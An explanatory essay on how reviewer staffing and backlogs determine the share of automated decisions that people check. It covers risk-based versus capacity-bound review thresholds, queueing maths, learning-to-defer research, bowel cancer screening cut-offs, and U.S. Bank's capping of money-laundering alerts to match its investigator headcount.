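# How Reviewer Staffing and Backlogs Set the Share of Automated Decisions That People Check

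## How automated systems send cases to people, and what reviewer hours allow

Banks, tax offices, benefit agencies and social media companies use automated systems to handle far more cases than their staff could read. Most let the system decide the cases that look clear and send the rest to a human reviewer. Sending a case to a reviewer is called deferral, and the deferral rate is the share of all cases deferred. In principle, the rate depends on risk, so that people see the cases where a mistake is likely or would be serious. But when there are more risky cases than reviewers have time to check, the rate often depends on their hours instead.

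*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of letting a model withhold a decision to work published in 1970. It describes two situations in which a model should do so. The first is ambiguity, where the known facts fit more than one answer, as when an honest payment and a fraudulent one look alike. The second is novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. In both situations a human expert can take over, and the organisation still saves time as long as such cases are few. Their number depends on the threshold the operator sets for withholding a decision.

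*Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) describes how retail banks check card payments for fraud. A model gives each payment a fraud score, the bank applies its own rules, and a high enough score produces an alert. An alert is a case that an automated monitoring system flags for a person to investigate. Many alerts lead only to a message to the customer's phone. If the customer does not answer, or the automatic route cannot handle that kind of payment, a fraud specialist searches the account's history and may contact the customer.

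The review threshold is the score or rule above which a case goes to a reviewer. Banks usually set it from past data, so on some days it produces more alerts than the specialists can review. The bank then drops the surplus or adds it to the backlog, which is the cases sent for review but not yet decided. Shen and Kurshan put the dropped alerts at well over 30% of processing capacity in heavy periods, though they name no bank and show no data for the figure.

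### Two ways to set a review threshold

Take a company whose system receives 100,000 cases a day. A wrong decision costs $200 and a review costs $5. If reviewers always catch the error, a review is worth its price whenever the chance of error times $200 comes to more than $5, that is, whenever the chance of error is above 2.5%. In general, with p for the chance of error, C for the cost of an error and c for the cost of a review:

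defer when p × C > c, or equivalently when p > c / C.

A threshold set at that point, where the expected cost of an error equals the cost of a review, is called a risk-based threshold. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. If reviewers catch only four in five errors, each review prevents less expected loss, and the threshold rises to about 3.1%. The rule does not account for the number of reviewers.

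If the company has 20 reviewers who each work six hours a day and spend six minutes on a case, they can finish 1,200 cases a day. This is their reviewer capacity, the number of cases that the available reviewers can finish in a given period. With a capacity-bound threshold, the company ranks its cases by risk and sends reviewers as many of the riskiest as they can finish. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact rule for fraud detection. If inspectors can look at a share k of all cases, the best fixed threshold is the score that a share 1 − k of cases fall below. Here k is 1.2%, so the threshold is the 98.8th percentile of scores. The $200 and the $5 do not affect this threshold.

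Suppose that 3,000 of the day's cases have more than a 2.5% chance of error, but reviewers can check only 1,200. If the company sends all 3,000 to review, the backlog grows by 1,800 a day. To prevent this, it must raise the threshold until only 1,200 cases remain above it. Suppose the new threshold is 6%, and the 1,800 cases between 2.5% and 6% have an average chance of error of 4%. Without review, errors in these cases cost 1,800 × 4% × $200 = $14,400 a day, while reviewing them would have cost $9,000. The higher threshold therefore loses $5,400 a day, but if customers bear the $200 cost of each error, the loss will not appear in the company's accounts.

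If volume then doubles to 200,000 cases a day, with the same mix of cases and the same staff, the reviewers still finish 1,200, so the deferral rate falls from 1.2% to 0.6%. They now see one in five of the cases that deserve review, down from two in five. Someone who read only the deferral rate could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the model, even though the cases are no safer.

It is hard to tell from a review rule how its threshold was set. Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule under a stated review cost has the same form as the best rule under a required share of automatic decisions. In both, the machine decides when the risk is below some number and defers when it is above. Only the source of the number differs, so an instruction to review every score over 870 could have come from either.

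It is also reasonable to start from capacity. As Franc and colleagues point out, the harm from an error and the resources a review takes are sometimes measured in different units, so nobody can set their ratio with much confidence. Once the hours are fixed, ranking cases by risk and working from the top is the right way to spend them. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, prove this for a related problem, in which a public agency with limited staff tries to find the people in greatest need.

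They also ask whether such an agency should buy a better model or more screening capacity. If the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes, and the agency can screen no more people than it is looking for, a small increase in capacity finds more of the people in need than an equally small increase in explained variation. The pattern held in records of German jobseekers. The comparison leaves out prices, and a caseworker may cost more than a software upgrade. But an agency that wants to find the poorest 5% and can screen only 1% will miss at least four-fifths of them, however good its model.

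### Bowel cancer screening, where the thresholds are public

Bowel cancer screening programmes publish their review thresholds, which banks usually do not, and they too must match the number of cases they refer to the staff available. A laboratory measures traces of blood in a stool sample, and people above a cut-off are invited for further tests, often a colonoscopy, which requires scarce specialists and equipment. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* gives cut-offs of 15 micrograms of blood per gram of stool for the Czech programme, 20 for Denmark, 30 for France and 120 for England. Someone with a reading of 50 would therefore be invited for further tests in Prague or Paris but not in London.

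The Netherlands started in 2014 with a cut-off of 15 and raised it to 47 after half a year. According to *Socioeconomic differences in participation and diagnostic yield*, more people took part than planners had expected, more of them tested positive, and a smaller share of the positives had disease. An Austrian study, *Evaluation of the Burgenland PREvention trial of colorectal cancer Disease*, reports that false positives exceeded what the Dutch system could handle. I would not attribute the change to capacity alone, however.

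If fewer of the people who test positive are ill than planners assumed, the person just above the cut-off is also at lower risk than assumed, and a cut-off based only on risk would have moved up too. A simulation at the time predicted that the higher cut-off would prevent a similar number of deaths.

England gives clearer evidence. According to Cancer Research UK, the country's official advisers consider 20 the optimal cut-off and recommend working towards it over time, taking capacity into account among other considerations. In January 2026 England began a phased move from 120 to 80, due to finish by March 2028. NHS England (2026) estimates that this step alone will mean 35% more screening colonoscopies a year. Scotland has used 80 from the start (UK National Screening Committee, 2026). The authorities in England have therefore published both the cut-off they think best, 20, and the one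 they are ready to staff, 80.

### Load, backlogs and waiting times

Load is the number of cases arriving for review divided by reviewer capacity. In the worked example, sending all 3,000 cases gives a load of 3,000 / 1,200 = 2.5. When load stays above 1, the backlog grows without limit. After 20 working days, the backlog in the example is 36,000 cases, which reviewers would need 30 working days to clear even if no new cases arrived.

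Organisations often commit to a service level, a target for how quickly reviews are finished, such as 90% within 21 days. If this company counts in working days and takes cases in order of arrival, its backlog reaches 21 days of work on day 14. Every case that arrives after that will miss the 21-day limit.

Little's law relates backlog to waiting time. The average number of cases in a system equals the average arrival rate times the average time a case spends there. If a team receives and finishes 1,200 cases a day and has 6,000 in the system on average, the average case spends five days there. *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that the law holds because a case in the queue is also a case that is waiting. Each day that a case sits there adds one case-day to a running total. Dividing that total by the number of days gives the average backlog, and dividing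 it by the number of cases gives the average wait.

The law holds exactly over any finite period, whatever order reviewers work in, so outsiders can work out any one of the three quantities from the other two. If the backlog is growing, however, the calculation understates how long unfinished cases will eventually take, because it counts only the waiting that took place within the period.

Waits appear well before the load reaches 1. Cases arrive in clumps and some take longer than others, and a reviewer cannot save up an idle hour for a busy afternoon. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary a good deal around their average. The average number of cases in the system, including the one under review, is then load / (1 − load). For a reviewer who needs six minutes per case on average, Little's law turns that number into working time:

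| Load | Average cases in the system | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 95% | 19 | 2 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 10 hours |

Raising the load from 80% to 90% adds half an hour to the wait, and raising it from 95% to 99% adds eight hours. When twenty reviewers share one queue, cases wait less at the same load because any free reviewer can take the next one, but waits still grow without limit as the load approaches 100%. A threshold set by reviewer capacity therefore needs some slack. If the company raises its threshold until an average of 1,200 cases a day go to review, the load is 100% and the queue never stabilizes. To keep the load at 90%, it can send only 1,080 cases a day.

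Uneven review times lengthen the queue further. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, calculate the average wait before a review starts by multiplying load / (1 − load) by the average review time and by a factor that grows with the spread of review times. One of their examples compares manual work, which averages 60 minutes a task, with AI-assisted work, which averages 51 minutes but occasionally returns as a long repair job. When one task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for assisted work. Assisted work has the shorter wait only once arrivals pass about three-quarters of the manual team's capacity.

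Arrivals and staffing also change from day to day, so a fixed threshold will send reviewers too many posts in some periods and too few in others, as Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. That paper and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) present rules that respond to the length of the queue.

### What can give way

The company's 20 reviewers have 7,200 minutes a day between them, and 3,000 cases at six minutes each need 18,000. Something has to change, and there are six candidates:

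- The threshold. The line rises, and the machine decides 1,800 cases that deserved a person.
- The scope of monitoring. The company stops scoring some products or customers altogether. The threshold keeps its old value, but fewer cases ever meet it.
- The queue. Every case keeps its place in line, and the backlog grows by 1,800 a day.
- The minutes per case. Reviewers get through all 3,000 at 2.4 minutes each, and they miss more.
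- The default outcome, which is what happens to a case if no reviewer decides it before a deadline. The payment goes through, or the claim fails, because time ran out. In Shen and Kurshan's simulation, once the day's capacity is gone, every remaining payment counts as honest.
- The budget. The company employs 50 reviewers instead of 20, and a few more if it wants short waits.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that a busy queue can raise the threshold for checking and cut the minutes per case at once, even when reviewers aren't careless. Each minute on one case delays all the cases behind it, so a minute of review causes more total delay when the queue is congested. A reviewer who takes that delay into account checks fewer drafts and spends less time on each draft of a given risk. In their numerical example, the threshold rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9% as risky drafts become more common.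 The size of that rise depends on the values they chose, but its direction follows from the model. A draft of a given risk therefore gets less checking when more of the work is risky.

These adjustments also differ in how easy they are to see. A backlog shows up in the count of open cases, and extra staff show up in the budget. A raised threshold is harder to notice because it leaves a short queue and reviewers meet their targets.

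### How to tell whether capacity set the line

The cases closest to the threshold give the best evidence. Their marginal yield is the share of problems found, or the money recovered, among them. A risk-based threshold is set where the chance of an error equals the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, so the share of problems near it should be close to $5 / $200, or 2.5%. If cases just below the threshold are wrong much more often than that, the company is skipping reviews that would save more than they cost, most likely because it has no reviewers available to do them.

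Ordinary records can't show whether the review threshold has drifted, because nobody reviews the cases below it. Shen and Kurshan note that fraud in a dropped alert is never labeled as fraud, so it is also missing from the data the bank uses later. To check the threshold, reviewers can run a below-threshold test, in which they sample cases just under it and count how many the system should have sent. In a sample of 400, the company should expect about 10 errors if the threshold is based on risk and nearly 24 if it has drifted up to 6%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

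The average yield is a poor substitute because the riskiest cases pull it up. Reviewers may find errors in 15% of the cases they see under either kind of threshold. What counts as a problem also varies by field. For a US bank watching for money laundering, it is usually an alert that leads to a suspicious activity report, which the bank must file with the government when it finds activity that may be criminal.

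A high yield below the review threshold does not prove that reviewer capacity determined the threshold. The company may have set it years ago and forgotten it, or may consider errors less serious than its critics do, especially errors that harm other people. Changes in case volume help distinguish these explanations. When volume doubles, a risk-based threshold sends 6,000 cases to reviewers instead of 3,000, and a forgotten one also sends about twice as many as before. A capacity-bound threshold keeps sending 1,200 until the company hires more reviewers.

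## Mathematical rules for deferring cases when reviewers are busy

Computer scientists study whether to decide a case automatically or send it to a person under the name "learning to defer". For most of the field's history, methods such as Chow's rule, which sets a risk-based threshold, assigned every review the same penalty, whether the reviewer was idle or had a month of work waiting. Lykouris and Weng compare this to paying an outside reviewer a fixed fee.

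Later researchers allowed for reviewers' mistakes and for teams of several experts, but they mostly used a fixed penalty for each case sent to a reviewer, or no penalty. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue that a fixed penalty does not suit a real workplace, because people work different shifts and take days off. A penalty that leads to 1,200 reviews on an ordinary day still leads to 1,200 when the team can finish only 600. In newer models, the penalty rises as the queue grows.

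### The price of one more case in the queue

Saketos and colleagues work out this price for a language model that answers questions, with a team of experts behind it. Time runs in rounds. In each round a question may arrive, and the model produces an answer and a confidence level. The system either releases the answer or sends the question to the experts' queue, which has a fixed number of places. Each round can bring three kinds of cost:

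- a holding cost for every question already in the queue
- a review cost if the system defers the new question
- an error cost, c, if the system releases a wrong answer

Holding costs also accrue after the last round until the experts have cleared the queue. The best policy minimizes the expected total.

Suppose b questions are waiting when a new one arrives. The marginal cost of deferral, M(b), is the review cost plus the expected rise in all later costs from making the queue one question longer. The extra question can lengthen later waits. It can also take a place that a riskier question will need, so that the system has to release an answer it would otherwise have deferred. Releasing the new answer costs c × (1 − accuracy) on average, where accuracy is the share of correct answers among all answers at the same confidence level. The best policy takes the cheaper option:

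defer when c × (1 − accuracy) > M(b), or equivalently when accuracy < 1 − M(b) / c.

The following numbers are invented. A wrong answer costs 100, and the model has produced an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

| Queue | M(b) | Defer if accuracy is below | What happens to the 80% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10 | 90% | An expert checks it |
| Long | 40 | 60% | The system releases it |
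| Full | No place left | Never defer | The system releases it |

Releasing the answer costs 20 on average, which is more than 10 and less than 40. A case goes to review when its chance of error exceeds M(b) / c, which rises from 10% to 40% as the queue grows. This is Chow's rule with M(b) in place of the fixed cost of a review. The two rules would be identical if waiting cost nothing and the queue never filled up.

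When the queue is full, the system releases without review even an answer that is almost certainly wrong. The best policy makes this less likely by becoming more selective as the queue fills, saving the last places for the worst answers.

M(b) also depends on how many rounds are left. It is easiest to calculate in the last round, when no more questions will arrive. In their experiments, Saketos and colleagues set the error cost at 1, the review cost at 0.25 and the holding cost at 0.03 per question per round. The experts had a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round. If M were fixed at 0.25, the system would defer every answer with an accuracy below 75%. In the last round, a question that joins an empty queue adds about 1.9 rounds of waiting, which raises M to 0.31 and lowers the cut-off to 69%. If seven questions are already waiting, one more adds about 22 rounds of waiting, which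 raises M to 0.91 and lowers the cut-off to 9%.

The authors prove that the best policy's cut-off is never higher than the one it uses when the queue is empty in the last round, which is 69% here. They also find that the cut-off rises when experts work faster, so the system defers even answers that are fairly likely to be right.

### Why fixed thresholds fail

Lykouris and Weng study the moderation of social media posts. When a post arrives, the system immediately keeps or removes it and may also send it to a reviewer, who can reverse the decision. The only information the system has about a post is its type, while the reviewer can tell whether the post itself is harmful. Platforms typically set two fixed thresholds on a post's expected harm. They remove posts above the upper threshold, keep posts below the lower one, and review those in between.

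This sends reviewers some of the wrong posts, because the system can be sure about a post with middling expected harm. Suppose that mild insults are all very slightly harmful, while four in five war videos are vicious propaganda and the rest are news reports. The insults fall between the thresholds, although a reviewer would change little by checking them. Reviewers would do more good by checking the videos, which fall above the upper threshold, so the system removes the news reports along with the propaganda.

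Fixed thresholds also handle changes in workload badly. In the paper's simplest example, there is one type of post, one post arrives in every period, and a reviewer finishes a post in half of the periods. Because all the posts look alike to the system, a fixed threshold sends either all of them to review or none. If it sends none, the platform bears the full expected loss from its mistakes. If it sends all, the queue grows until posts wait for review longer than people keep viewing them, and in the long run at least two-thirds of the loss remains. Promptly reviewing half the posts would halve the loss.

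The authors' rule therefore looks at the queue each time a post arrives:

1. It takes the expected loss per period if nobody reviews the post. This is the smaller of the expected loss from keeping it and the expected loss from removing it.
2. It multiplies that by the post's lifetime, the number of periods in which people will view it. The result is the loss that a prompt review would avoid.
3. It multiplies the avoided loss by a weight, which is smaller when posts have longer lifetimes or there are more types.
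4. It sends the post to review if the result is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

Suppose there are two types of post, both with a lifetime of 50 periods. The paper's formula then gives a weight of 1 / √(2 × 50) = 0.1. If the expected loss is 1 per period, a review avoids a loss of 50, and the system sends the post to review if no more than five of its type are waiting. If the expected loss is 0.2 per period, the system sends it only if no more than one is waiting. These losses and lifetimes are invented.

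Queue length measures congestion because a wrongly classified post does damage in every period it waits, and Little's law relates total waiting time to queue length. The rule also keeps the queue short by not admitting more posts of a type once enough of them are waiting. Reviewers work on the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how quickly they can review each type, and take the oldest post first.

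The authors judge the rule by its regret, which is how much more it loses than an ideal plan with the same reviewers, advance knowledge of arrival rates and staffing, and no review delays. Under policies that review everything or review nothing, regret per period can grow in proportion to the posts' lifetime. Under the queue-based rule, it grows at most with the square root of the lifetime. If posts stay in view four times as long, regret can quadruple under the simple policies, while the limit for the queue-based rule only doubles. The authors also prove that, in the worst case, no deterministic policy that stays the same over time can improve on square-root growth.

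They tested the rule in a simulation of 500,000 periods, repeating a cycle in which nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. On average, 0.6 posts arrived per period. Nine reviewers could finish 0.45 posts per period, and two could finish 0.1. The regret of the queue-based rule stayed close to zero. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted its admissions in every period to the arrival rates and the number of reviewers on duty.

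### Learning only from cases that people review

The rules so far assume that the accuracy of the system's decisions is known. In practice, the system has to learn it from reviewers' corrections, and it gets none for cases that nobody reviews. This is called selective feedback, and the unlabeled fraud in dropped alerts is one example. A long queue makes this worse because the corrections arrive late.

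A few lucky early results can therefore cause a lasting error. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, but the first few answers that experts check all happen to be correct. The system then treats answers at that level as safe and stops deferring them, so experts never review the later answers that would reveal the mistake. To prevent this, Saketos and colleagues have the system assume the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. This makes it more likely to defer answers when it has few relevant reviews, and the extra caution decreases as reviews accumulate.

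Regret here is the extra loss compared with a policy that knows every accuracy from the start. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. With a hundred times as many questions, regret is about ten times as large, so the extra loss per question shrinks towards zero. Provably, no method can do substantially better in general.

Lykouris and Weng show that this kind of caution can fail if the system also decides which cases reviewers see first. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. People view a video for a much shorter time than a text post, so reviewing a video avoids less loss. The system assumes the highest plausible loss for anything unfamiliar, but the queue of text posts is still always longer. Reviewers work on the longest queue, so they almost certainly never see a video. With no data on videos, the system estimates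 their average harm at zero and keeps them all. Reviewers also saw no videos in a simulation of 100,000 periods with similar settings.

The paper solves this with a second queue that holds a single post. When it is still unclear whether a type of post is harmful on average, the system may put one such post in this queue, and reviewers take it before anything else. Like a below-threshold test, this uses a little reviewer time on cases that would otherwise get none.

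### Daily limits on fraud alerts

To keep card-fraud alerts within a fixed daily limit, Shen and Kurshan trained a program to choose a new alert threshold every hour, based on the hour, the value of the fraud caught and missed, the capacity already used and the current threshold. A threshold set too low in the morning uses up the day's capacity, while one set too high misses fraud when specialists have time to spare. The program learns by trial and error, and its reward is the value of fraud caught minus the value missed, multiplied by the hour of the day so that the program does not concentrate on the morning.

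This approach reduced fraud losses compared with fixed thresholds in tests on 724,000 credit card transactions from 2016, of which 1.63% were fraudulent. A bank would find the reward harder to calculate than the researchers did, because the calculation requires the value of missed fraud, which the bank knows only partly when it drops alerts.

Each analyst also has a limit on how many cases they can review. If one analyst is better than everyone else at every kind of case, a method that ignores workload will send that analyst everything. Alves and colleagues built a system that enforces individual limits. One model estimates how likely the machine is to be right about each case, and another estimates this for each analyst. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's limit. Managers can change the limits every day without retraining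 the models.

The authors tested the system on one million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, which were modelled on real applications. A separate model chose which applications to flag. Nine simulated analysts and a machine classifier shared the flagged cases, each receiving about a tenth, with some variation between tests. The authors ran 25 variations of each of six settings, which combined two alert rates with three ratios between the costs of false alarms and missed fraud.

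They report that the new system reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. Their main comparison was a method that gives each case to the best available analyst, or to the next-best if that person is full. The new system did significantly better in five of the six settings. In the sixth, the comparison was inconclusive, and the system was also no better than assigning cases at random.

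Some earlier methods train the machine to specialise in the cases it will keep, which makes it perform worse on those it is likely to defer. Alves and colleagues advise against this because, when staff are short, the machine may have to decide the deferred cases too.

### Choosing the number of reviewers

All these methods take the number of reviewers as given. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) choose the number of reviewers together with the level of an automatic filter. The filter leaves up posts that look safe and sends the rest to reviewers. They add up four costs: the filter's mistakes, reviewers' pay, wrong classifications after the filter, and delay. Sending fewer posts to reviewers saves pay but lets more harmful posts through.

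In their simulation, 10,000 harmful and 40,000 safe posts arrive per unit of time, and a reviewer can handle either 50 harmful posts or 200 safe ones. Without a filter, the platform would need 10,000 / 50 + 40,000 / 200 = 400 reviewers. If the filter removed half of the safe posts and no harmful ones, it would need 300. The authors tried three sets of costs:

| Main cost | Loss from letting one harmful post through | Pay for reviewing one harmful post |
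|---|---|---|
| Harm | 200 | 16 |
| Pay | 20 | 160 |
| Neither | 20 | 16 |

When harm is the main concern, it is best to filter little and hire many reviewers. When reviewers' pay is the main concern, it is best to filter heavily and hire few. When neither dominates, the best level of filtering is somewhere in between.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with a common industry practice, in which a platform filters as many posts as it can while ensuring that a required share of them really are safe. They tried requirements from 93% to 97%. The total cost varied by about 10% to 150%, depending on the requirement and the set of costs, so choosing an accuracy requirement could be an expensive staffing decision.

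However, their model does not determine how much spare capacity to keep. In the model, the platform chooses a filter and then hires just enough reviewers to handle the average amount of arriving work, a load of about 1. A manager therefore cannot use it to judge whether hiring another 10% would reduce delay enough to justify the pay.

### Reviewer errors, costs and risk scores

Saketos and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right, as do Lykouris and Weng. If experts are instead right 90% of the time and their mistakes cost as much as the machine's, the cut-off becomes 90% − M(b) / c. In the invented example, it falls from 90% to 80% when the queue is empty and from 60% to 50% when it is long. The simulated analysts in the fraud study were much less reliable. In one typical setting, they misjudged 27% of the flagged applications, mostly by rejecting honest customers.

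The company also has to know the cost of an error, and misjudging that cost matters most when reviewers are busy. Suppose it counts only half of the true cost, 50 instead of 100, because customers bear the rest. If M(b) stays the same, the cut-off falls from 90% to 80% when the queue is empty, but from 60% to 20% when the queue is long. The company would then defer very little on busy days, even though it would seem almost as careful as before on quiet ones.

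Risk scores can mislead too. Saketos and colleagues had two language models answer each question 20 times and used the agreement between the answers as the confidence score. On two sets of mathematics questions, the score was informative enough that a rule that simply trusted it was competitive with their method. On medical exam questions, the score was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%, and the same rule had 20 to 65 times the regret of their best learning method.

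An organisation can correct for such errors if it has measured them. Lee and colleagues simulated a review queue with real online comments and a classifier that was right 88% of the time overall but only 55% for its worst category. Delay costs were higher when they took the classifier's labels at face value than when they knew the true ones, and adjusting the order of review for its known error rates closed about 30% of that gap. But error rates change as people find new ways to commit fraud or break a platform's rules, and the organisation needs fresh reviews to notice.

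### A good threshold does not mean enough reviewers

The models strongly support adjusting the review threshold as the queue grows or shrinks, because each review delays other cases. The exact formulas depend on each model's assumptions, but this reason applies under all of them.

Regret compares a policy with the best one available to the same staff, so low regret does not show that an organisation has enough reviewers. In Lykouris and Weng's example with one post per period, a reviewer who can check half of the posts leaves half of the loss in place even under the ideal plan. If that reviewer's hours were halved, three-quarters of the loss would remain. A policy that matched the ideal plan would have no regret in either case, although the platform's users would be much worse off in the second.

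The calculations could still help a manager decide whether to hire. M(b) minus the direct cost of a review is roughly what the organisation would save by having one fewer case in the queue. If a review costs 5 in the invented example and M is 40, finishing one extra case would save about 35. When that saving stays well above the overtime cost per case, the organisation has too few reviewers by its own estimate of what errors and delays cost.

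## U.S. Bank and Wachovia: alerts capped to match the number of investigators

The best evidence of how a company set its review threshold is usually in its internal memos and test results, and much of that evidence is public for U.S. Bank. In 2018 its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, reached an agreement with prosecutors over how the bank had limited its money-laundering alerts from 2009 to 2014. The *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which the company accepted as true, draws on the bank's own memos and emails, though prosecutors chose what to include.

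### From a transaction to a suspicious activity report

US banks must monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The duty covers transactions of $5,000 or more if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. Banks usually monitor transactions after the money has moved, so when they miss an alert, the police lose a lead but the bank loses nothing at the time.

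U.S. Bank used a commercial monitoring system called SearchSpace, which had two main tools. The Security Blanket scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The Queries were 22 rules for detecting particular signs of suspicious activity. When either tool produced an alert, an investigator could examine the account's history and ask the customer's branch for an explanation. The investigator then closed the alert or filed a suspicious activity report. A bank generally has 30 days to file after it detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

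In April 2011, for example, SearchSpace flagged cash withdrawals from an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender. An analyst found 17 withdrawals, the largest for $250,000, and sent the branch a list of questions. A branch employee replied that he was hesitant to contact such a valuable customer. With the deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without giving an explanation or filing a report. A federal court convicted Tucker of racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering in 2017. The bank failed to report Tucker even though a person had reviewed the alert, and prosecutors treated that failure as a separate offence from the bank's limits on alerts.

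### How U.S. Bank limited its alerts

When the bank began using SearchSpace in 2004, it followed the vendor's advice and set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. The cut-off score was set at whatever level filled this quota, making it a capacity-bound threshold. The quota fell from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. A risk-based threshold would normally have produced more alerts as transactions increased.

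In internal memos, the bank usually justified the cuts by arguing that investigators should spend their time on Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. That would justify moving staff to Queries from the other tool, but it doesn't explain why the bank also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts. The minutes of the meetings on Queries record no reason for those caps.

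Two further practices reduced the number of alerts that people saw:

- Investigators reviewed only a selection of the alerts on wire transfers. In June 2013 the system flagged more than 57,000 customers, some of them possibly counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.
- After an account had triggered an alert, Queries could not flag it again for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) cites a review of three Queries which concluded that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

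U.S. Bank had between 25 and 30 investigators for much of the period. In 2012, when it held more than $340 billion in assets, it had 32 by the prosecutors' count and 30 by FinCEN's. It paid them less than the market rate, and competitors were hiring them away. In internal notes, an employee wrote that the number of Query alerts the bank worked depended increasingly on staffing alone, and called this a risk.

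In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer sent the chief compliance officer a memo comparing that year's expected workload with 2007. Suspicious activity reports were on course to be 47% higher, inquiries from law enforcement 123% higher and recommendations to close accounts 160% higher. Staff had grown by 15.6%. The memo described the team as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. The anti-money-laundering officer got no answer and sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

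The shortage also kept the bank from adding new kinds of alerts. In July 2010 employees proposed a database that would prompt a review whenever the bank received a subpoena or similar legal demand about a customer. They expected it to generate 340 alerts a month. The same officer replied that this was not practical until the bank had the staff to review them.

A new anti-money-laundering officer joined in July 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds, but it chose scores that would reproduce the old limit of 500. The monthly count then ranged from 380 to 610. Only the bank's internal records showed how it had chosen the thresholds, which otherwise looked risk-based. The caps on Queries remained until 2014.

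### What the below-threshold tests found

From at least 2007, the bank ran below-threshold tests on several Queries, counting how many sampled alerts led to a suspicious activity report. The December 2009 memo gave results for items less than 10% outside the SearchSpace threshold. By October the team had tested 47 of them, and 17 had led to a report. The memo put the rate at 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%.

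In November 2011, the employee responsible for the tests told the anti-money-laundering officer that, over the past year, an average of 30% to 80% of the alerts the bank would normally have ignored had led to a report, depending on which of the four Queries was tested. FinCEN gives an overall average of 50%.

These rates are hard to reconcile with a threshold based on risk. Under such a threshold, a bank could justify skipping alerts with a 50% yield only if avoiding a missed report were worth less than the cost of two investigations. For alerts with an 80% yield, it would have to be worth less than the cost of 1.25 investigations. Nobody has set an agreed value for avoiding a missed report, so there is no exact cutoff to compare the rates with. The law leaves little room for such a calculation anyway, since a bank must report whatever it has reason to suspect.

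Members of the committee that set the limits wanted to review more alerts, but they had no investigators to do it. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The committee's reason, according to its minutes, was that most of the customers identified in the tests would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed in the ordinary way. But fewer than half of the customers in the small sample behind this claim had crossed it, and the analysis did not account for the delay for those who did.

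According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the resources to address. The employee who wrote the minutes deliberately left this out, partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them.

Around 2014, a consultant hired by the bank sampled 68 accounts that Queries had flagged the year before but that fell below the alert limits. The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). That standard is looser than the one for filing a report, but the result is within the range of the bank's own tests.

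### Why the later look-back had a lower yield

An October 2015 consent order between the OCC and the bank required the bank to review past transactions. The review removed the limits on alerts and added activity that the bank had not monitored properly. It produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. The yield of reports from alerts was about 9%, far below the 30% to 80% in the earlier tests.

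FinCEN groups the late reports by the part of the look-back that produced them. The averages in the last column are calculated from FinCEN's rounded totals.

| Part of the look-back | Reports | Value of transactions | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caps in the monitoring software | 987 | Over $220 million | About $220,000 |
| Queries | 541 | Over $90 million | About $170,000 |
| Transfers through a large money transmitter | 431 | Over $12 million | About $28,000 |
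| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | Over $380 million | About $2.3 million |

One likely reason for the lower yield is that the look-back also covered alerts much further from the threshold. The tests sampled alerts just outside it, where suspicious activity should be most common among the unreviewed cases. For example, if 1,000 alerts near the threshold had a yield of 40% and 9,000 further away had a yield of 5%, the yield across all 10,000 would be 8.5%.

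The two exercises also covered different activity. The bank had reported test results for only four Queries. The look-back included money transfers, high-risk customers and Security Blanket alerts, which the bank considered less productive. The tests had not covered the last two parts in the table, which account for 593 of the 2,121 reports.

The published figures do not include the number of alerts from each part, so the yield for the capped alerts alone is unknown. If their 1,528 reports came from 5,000 alerts, the yield was about 31%, within the range of the tests, but if they came from 20,000, it was about 8%.

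Chance is unlikely to explain the number of reports in 2009. If the true reporting rate near the threshold had been 9%, the 47 items tested that year would have led to about four reports, but they led to 17.

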